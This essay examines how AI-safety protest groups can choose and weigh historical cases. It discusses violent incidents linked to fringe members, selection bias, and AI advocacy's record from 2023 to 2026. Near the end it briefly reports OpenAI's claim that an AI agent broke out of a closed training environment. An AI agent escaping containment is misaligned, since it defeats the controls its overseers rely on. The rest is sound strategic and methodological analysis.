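On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told the police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to go there and "murder people". Earlier that week he had allegedly assaulted a fellow member who refused him access to the group's money. Stop AI expelled him, warned the police and the companies, and repeated its commitment to nonviolence. He disappeared, and no attack on the offices followed.

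Other campaigners immediately worried about guilt by association. Anton Leicht had warned two months earlier that a popular movement would expose respectable organisations to this risk. An article in Techdirt treated the incident as a warning about "AI Doomerism" in general, and PauseAI publicly disowned the co-founder, who had once been involved with the group. The incident hurt Stop AI, which lost its momentum, according to Goldman.

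Harm to other groups would appear as fewer volunteers, donations or meetings with politicians, or less public support for regulating AI, than there would otherwise have been. No published figures seem to show any of these effects. A survey that happened to be under way on 21 November would allow the same comparison as in Barcelona, and the groups' own records of new members would also help.

Less than five months after the lockdown, in April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Researchers can therefore look for an effect of the lockdown alone only in the months between the two events. The man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and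 stopped posting when he learned that it would. His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis.

Holly Elmore was travelling to Washington that week to prepare a demonstration and meet members of Congress, but ended up answering questions about the attack instead. This was a real but small setback. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even without calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism against technology, answered that it would be wrong to blame the violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. Neither claim shows whether the attack made regulation less likely.

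Doug McAdam was more hopeful. He told CNN that radical outbursts can make moderates more credible, and that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, feared such attacks would give a peaceful movement a bad name. OpenAI's staff seemed to disagree about how to respond. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences, while Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to lumping all critics together. Wolfe softened the objection after reading Lehane's remarks in full.

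The movement grew after both incidents, with a national walkout in October 2026 and a march of hundreds in London in November. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for AI development to slow down in September (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026), so the incidents did not make the demand too disreputable to repeat. But AI also advanced quickly in those months, and alarm at its progress could have brought in more supporters than the violence drove away.

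## Choosing past cases for AI strategy and weighing them

In 2023, Charlie Harrison, who studied Europe's campaign against GM crops, also surveyed protests against several other technologies, looking for precedents for AI protest. For this summer research project, he spent only two to four hours on each case and asked anyone who knew a case better to correct him. He explained how he chose his cases and put numbers on his conclusions, so readers can check what the cases support.

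### Harrison's survey

Harrison was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who asked in *The Coming Wave* whether humanity had ever said no to a powerful technology. Suleyman drew his cases from general-purpose technologies, such as printing and electricity, which spread through a whole economy. Some societies resisted them, but all eventually adopted them, and Suleyman expected AI to spread the same way. Harrison answered that individual inventors had developed most of those technologies, whereas a few huge companies build the leading AI models while the United States and China compete. He also thought that a short delay might make AI safer, even if no society can refuse a technology forever.

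To find better comparisons, Harrison asked what drove each technology's development, including who was building it and how much scientific, strategic and commercial value it had. He also asked why people wanted restraint, for example whether they feared a future catastrophe and whether some event had already shown the danger. Finally, he looked for cases where protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, might have made a difference.

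| Outcome | What protest added, by Harrison's estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Changes to British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering test | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
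| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

Each range is the probability of the outcome with protest minus its probability without protest. Harrison first defined it as 100% minus the probability without protest, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain to happen. For example, if a government had a 60% chance of banning a product with protest and a 40% chance without it, protest added 20 percentage points, but the original formula would give 60.

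The numbers are guesses, but their order is mostly plausible. Harrison gives protest more credit for Reagan's change of course than for the treaties, which fits the evidence on the nuclear freeze. He gives it less credit for SPICE than for SCoPEx, largely because the SPICE project's leader attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent. By Harrison's account, the ETC Group also published its letter against SPICE later on the day the test was postponed, so the letter cannot have caused the postponement, although the funders may have expected such opposition. In Sweden, the ruling party also doubted that a few nuclear bombs would deter anyone and wanted to spend the money on the welfare state.

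In every case in the table, protesters asked for a technology to be held back, and it was. Harrison set aside other examples of restraint, such as the American supersonic airliner that lost its funding in 1971, because protest had mattered less or the technology was too different from AI. He did not include any technology that went ahead despite protest, such as nanotechnology or GM crops in the United States.

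This is a reasonable way to answer Suleyman, because one real case of restraint refutes the claim that there has never been one. But it cannot show how often protest works without including protests that failed, or how much protest adds on average without also including technologies that nobody protested against. Averaging the estimates in the table would not solve this, because they come only from cases where protesters got the outcome they wanted, so the table excludes protests that achieved nothing or did harm.

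Harrison's list does allow a test of whether a movement needs a disaster or discovery to win. He thought such events, including the Fukushima nuclear accident and the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer, were important to several campaigns. But Europeans turned against GM crops without any comparable demonstration of harm, so a movement can win without one.

A reader suggested that selection might also hide protesters' victories. An abandoned technology tends to look doomed in hindsight, so people forget that anyone campaigned against it. Harrison agreed with this point. The reader added that successful protests may be less familiar because they are short, while failing ones go on for years. If the reader is right, some victories are missing from the record as well as many defeats, and nobody can tell which omission is larger without a list of campaigns.

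### Whether AI is too valuable to restrain

Another reader objected that none of the companies in Harrison's cases could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments did not see their products as uniquely important to national competitiveness. On this view, AI is more like the railways. Harrison replied that Sweden and the United States had both considered nuclear weapons important to their security. He also pointed out that a 2010 German law letting nuclear power stations run longer was expected to earn their owners about €73 billion in extra profit, but the government reversed the policy the next year, after Fukushima.

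Harrison's comparison of lobbying spending is now badly out of date. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, which he thought was probably more than AI companies were spending. OpenAI was worth about $30 billion when he wrote. By spring 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the political network Leading the Future alone claimed to have raised $140 million, although its reported total was a little over half that.

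Protesters have still helped to restrain valuable technologies, but the objection makes those cases less useful as a guide to AI, especially since the restraint often cost less than it appeared to. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to profit from selling substitutes. One estimate put the benefit to the United States of the international agreement on CFCs at $3.5 trillion and the cost at $21 billion, so the country would have gained even by acting alone. Harrison accepted that the leading AI models have no obvious substitute and that governments do not behave as if they would gain by stopping alone.

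AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a similar list in response to people who think that only a global police state could stop AI for long. The list includes American nuclear power, human cloning for military purposes and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and AI Impacts concludes that ordinary laws and institutions can hold a technology back for about 50 years. Like Harrison's survey, the examples show that this can happen. AI Impacts grants that most technologies face no ban and that successful bans took a concerted effort. One of its examples also shows why a signed treaty is a poor measure of success, because the Soviet Union agreed to give up biological weapons but kept developing them.

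Comparing past cases with AI itself is more useful for campaigners. Researchers can work on AI from almost anywhere and copy a finished model as software, which makes it harder to control than most technologies. But only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and training a leading model takes a lot of expensive hardware that governments can track. A campaign for limits on hardware therefore resembles the pressure on European supermarkets over GM food in that a few decisions could settle the matter, although the supermarkets gave up very little.

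### How little a hand-picked victory proves

Suppose a campaigner wants to know whether a tactic is useful. Campaigns that try it win 20% of the time if it is useful and 10% of the time, the same as all other campaigns, if it is useless. She looks through 30 campaigns that tried it until she finds one that won, then presents that victory as evidence that the tactic is useful.

She was almost certain to find one. The probability of at least one win in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.8%, if the tactic is useless, and 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%, if it is useful. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a *likelihood ratio* of about 1.04, which measures how much the evidence should change her mind. If she first thought the two possibilities equally likely, she should now put the probability that the tactic is useful at 51%.

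| What she learns | Probability if useless | Probability if useful | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 30 campaigns won | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.04 | 51% |
| A campaign she chose beforehand won | 10% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
| A campaign she chose beforehand lost | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Exactly one of 30 campaigns won | 14.1% | 0.9% | 0.07 | 6% |
| Exactly six of 30 campaigns won | 4.7% | 18.0% | 3.8 | 79% |

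How a victory bears on the tactic's usefulness depends on how she selected the campaign. If she had picked it before finding out how it ended, the win would double the odds that the tactic is useful. But if she reports that it was the only win among the 30, it is strong evidence that the tactic is useless. People who see only the victory on a website can't tell which case applies.

A single loss is weak evidence against a tactic, because most campaigns lose even when they use a helpful one. It takes about six losses to offset the evidence from one win, provided the campaigner chose all seven campaigns before knowing their outcomes. Campaigners who dismiss a tactic because of one famous failure, such as Occupy Wall Street, are therefore making a mistake too.

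A longer list of victories does not solve the problem if it came from a longer search. Someone who can look through 200 campaigns will find at least seven wins more than 99.9% of the time, even if the tactic is useless. This arithmetic underlies Özden's complaint that history offers an example for almost any strategy. Transformer's article, for instance, responds to the fear that talk of extinction breeds violence by pointing out that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. This example covers only one movement, and the writer already knew how it had turned out.

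The calculation assumes that she learns only whether each campaign won. Good process tracing could show her that the tactic worked in one case, but not whether it works 20% or 2% of the time.

### A procedure for choosing cases

A campaigner should begin by writing down the question, because different questions need different cases. One well-documented example is enough to show that a government has halted a profitable technology under public pressure, but learning how often that happens requires a fair sample. If she wants to know what would persuade an AI company to delay a model, she needs cases in which companies faced a costly demand, both those that agreed and those that refused.

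Next she should set the rules for including cases before looking up how any of them ended. For example, she might list every technology that drew a protest of at least 1,000 people in Europe or North America between 1950 and 2010, then choose 20 at random. The threshold is arbitrary, and it leaves out campaigns too weak to draw a crowd. But setting the rules first prevents her from deciding that a case is too different from AI only after learning that it failed.

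In 2019, two members of an internet forum each rated the success of a random quarter of Wikipedia's list of about 110 social movements, for a small reward. One judged that 9 of 28 movements had been major or total successes, while 11 had clearly failed or had no clear lasting success. The other found that about 48% had clearly succeeded as communities, but only 16% had clearly produced the change they wanted. The raters relied mostly on Wikipedia pages, and a movement needs some fame to be on the list, so the true rates are probably lower. Even so, their ratings took little work and give a better idea of the odds of success than any list of victories.

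The gap between 48% and 16% is a reason to record several outcomes for each case, with dates. Harrison's entry for Kazakhstan shows why. Protests that began in 1989 forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year, and the test site closed in 1991. The newly independent country gave up its nuclear weapons only in 1995, after American diplomacy and financial help with their removal. The protesters have a strong claim to ending the tests but a weak one to the disarmament. A researcher should also decide in advance which outcomes would count as harm, such as a new law against protest.

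An advocate who has no time to draw a random sample can pair each successful movement with a similar one that failed. For example, Germany gave up nuclear power after Fukushima, but France kept its reactors. Sweden dropped its plan for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, while Britain kept its weapons despite some of the largest disarmament marches in Europe. Unlike Sweden, Britain already had the bomb when the marches began, which suggests that a weapon may be easier to prevent than to remove. One pair of countries cannot establish that, but an advocate who studied only successful movements would have missed the comparison that suggests it.

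She then has to check how each win came about. Animal advocates have begun to use process tracing on their own work. In *Tracking Our Direct Impact*, Faunalytics describes using it on a story about its own influence, with guidance from an outside researcher. An organisation has an interest in the answer, so it helps if somebody else chooses the rival explanations.

Finally, she should ask whether the same mechanism exists for AI. Opponents stopped SCoPEx partly because Harvard had a reputation to protect and no large investment to recover. Harrison concluded that the best time for AI protests might have been the 2010s, when he thought universities still dominated the research. Companies concede when they would lose more by resisting, so a mechanism that depends on the target losing little by giving way may not work on a company with a large investment to recover.

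People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may feel they don't have time for all this. Akshyae Singh, who helps train people to make AI safety videos, complained to Transformer that people in the field rarely do anything without "absolute concrete proof". The complaint is fair if a group refuses to act until the research is finished. But the basic checks take little time. Harrison covered six technologies at two to four hours a case, so adding one matched losing case for each would have taken him another 12 to 24 hours.

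### How other researchers chose their cases

Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings, has followed parts of this procedure for years. *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (Harris, 2021) sets out the features that make a past movement comparable to the movement for farmed animals. They include how recent the past movement was, how much power it had, and how common the practice it opposed was in daily life. Harris gives particular weight to whether the people who would benefit led the movement.

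For this reason, the institute gives low priority to the American civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence movements, although activists cite them constantly. Harris uses Extinction Rebellion as an example of what can go wrong. Its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful civil resistance campaigns last three to six months. After three years of protests, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. Harris suggests that Hallam relied on movements led by people fighting for their own freedom, while environmentalists mostly campaign on behalf of others.

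AI campaigners do not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. They believe they are trying to save their own lives, but they do not suffer daily mistreatment as Black Americans did under segregation. Workers who have lost jobs to AI are closer to that position. The difference is a good reason to be cautious about using Gandhi and the Freedom Riders as models, though it is still a guess that those movements succeeded because the people who stood to benefit led them.

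Harris treats a movement's success as weak evidence for its methods and its failure as weak evidence against them. Harris puts more trust in patterns that recur across movements, partly because single cases contradict each other. For example, the lesson of the First World War seems to be to avoid escalation, while that of the Second seems to be to avoid appeasement. The historian Richard Evans thinks British politicians were applying the lesson about appeasement when they attacked Egypt in 1956.

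One of the strongest patterns comes from William Gamson's data. Only 1 of the 16 groups that tried to displace their opponents won new advantages (6%), compared with 25 of the 37 other groups (68%), a gap too large to put down to chance. The implications for AI are less clear. A campaign to take power away from AI executives would count as an attempt to displace them, a campaign for safety tests would not, and a campaign for a permanent ban would fall somewhere in between.

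Harris wrote five case studies, combined them with similar reports by other researchers, scored each movement for success and for its use of various tactics, and looked for correlations. The set included disappointments, such as the campaign for American prisoners' rights, which won better conditions for some prisoners while the prison population kept rising. Harris found that movements did better when professional bodies spoke up before the wider public joined in, and found weak evidence that making an issue more prominent can make laws harder to pass. The second finding, if true, would be a problem for PauseAI, which wants to make AI risk as prominent as possible.

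The results also show the limits of the method. More successful movements tended to use corporate campaigns less, even though such campaigns won the cage-free pledges. The antislavery movement was very successful and put little effort into companies, and with so few movements, one such case can produce a correlation. Harris knew which movements had won when assigning the scores. Testing many pairs of variables produces some false patterns by chance. Harris warned about the small sample and based the recommendations partly on a closer reading of the cases.

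In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy studied how small fields of research and advocacy grow. He chose cases mainly because they resembled the small field of AI risk as it stood in 2016 and had good sources. One place he looked for cases was a casebook of 100 outstanding foundation projects, which Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* had criticised for leaving out failures.

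Muehlhauser included two fields that had hardly grown, cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and the molecular nanotechnology that Drexler promoted. Advocates of both sought popular attention before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then worked to keep the advocates out. According to one cryonicist, specialists in freezing living tissue threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage tanks.

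This is a plausible warning to AI safety researchers about offending other computer scientists. But Muehlhauser acknowledges that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. To separate the explanations, he would have needed to compare these fields with one that had equally doubtful claims but more polite advocates, or one that had sound science but equally rude advocates.

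Muehlhauser's more encouraging conclusion, that conferences, fellowships and other obvious ways of building a field often work, is based mostly on fields that grew. The most instructive of these is the conservative legal movement in the United States, because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Its first law firms were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their principles whenever these threatened their profits. A 1980 report explained these failures, and donors moved their money to groups with a national focus, such as the Federalist Society. Muehlhauser could therefore compare two strategies with the same aims and some of the same donors. He also warned that the success of free-market economics might be hard to copy, because its ideas appealed to rich companies that could pay to spread them.

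This kind of research is difficult to do well. Animal Charity Evaluators planned a series of case studies of both successful and failed attempts to change society. According to its *Social Movement Analysis*, the group published studies of the children's rights and fat activist movements, but later discontinued the project because it no longer met the group's standards.

### AI advocacy's own record

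AI safety advocates now have some history of their own, and it is closer to their situation than the campaigns against the slave trade or CFCs. The table covers four of the best-known episodes since 2023, and because they are so well known, they probably make advocacy look more influential than it usually is. American state legislators introduced more than a thousand bills on AI in 2025 alone, and most failed.

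| Episode | Was the demand met? | What followed | Evidence that advocates caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a pause, 2023 | No | Much wider attention, a summit, some reporting rules | Weak |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | No, the governor vetoed it | An expert panel and a narrower law | Strong for the bill, moderate for the sequel |
| Laws in California and New York, 2025 | In part | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents | Fairly strong |
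| OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits, 2026 | Not yet | No agreed limit by early December | Unproven |

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including leading researchers, but no major company agreed to the pause. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. A researcher might mistakenly record this as compliance, although OpenAI had not accepted the pause.

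The letter's supporters can point to President Biden's order that October, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and to the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held in November. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so here too the result depends on the year in which a researcher stops counting. ChatGPT had also made AI a major political subject before the letter appeared. In 2015 the same institute had published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI researchers signed it, but ten years later there was still no treaty. The two letters are similar enough to suggest that timing explains a good deal of the difference in the attention they received.

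SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and undergo outside audits. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them.

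A researcher who stopped there would record a defeat, but Newsom also appointed a panel of experts, whose 2025 report recommended greater transparency. That September he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, after negotiating changes that weakened it.

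SB 1047 and SB 53 are close to a matched comparison because they share a state, governor and author. SB 53, which became law, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it. This fits the rule that companies fight a demand less when it costs them less, much as companies gave chickens more space but refused to change breeds. The panel's report and another year of progress in AI could also explain the result. Advocates deserve some credit for the law because they helped write and promote both bills. Their larger demand has still not become law, and nobody knows whether it would have done better if they had started with the smaller one.

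OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is the hardest to judge. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki had suggested a common measure a week earlier: perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

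Altman and Brockman's proposal resembles an earlier demand by protesters outside Anthropic's office, who in March asked company leaders to promise a pause if all their rivals agreed to one. A national walkout followed in October, and four nonprofits sued AI companies on 12 November. Campaigners could easily claim the later proposal as a victory, but its resemblance to the demand does not show that the demand led to it, and the March protest drew at most a couple of hundred people.

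There are several other explanations. OpenAI says that an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, at a "real competitive cost". A company in that position gains if its rivals have to be equally careful. Pressure may also have come from inside the industry. Constantin lists a July appeal involving 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the earlier calls that the proposal builds on. Campaigners may have influenced some of those employees, which would make advocacy an indirect cause.

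The idea was also older than the recent protests. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year. They also thought that people should decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The 2026 walkout therefore cannot have given them the idea, though it may have made them readier to return to it. The 2023 statement came two months after the pause letter, so advocates may have influenced it too.

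Nobody has yet had to give anything up under Altman and Brockman's proposal. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The nuclear freeze resolution that passed the House in 1983 was similarly vague. Campaigners can avoid a later argument about how to code the outcome by deciding now what counts as success, such as a published limit, an outside inspector and at least one model that a company holds back because of them.

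Drafts and messages from inside OpenAI would help settle who deserves credit for the proposal. If the escape and the September pause prompted it, serious work should have begun after them. A draft from the summer that discussed protests, polls or the risk of lawsuits would be much better evidence of the campaigners' influence than the order of events is.
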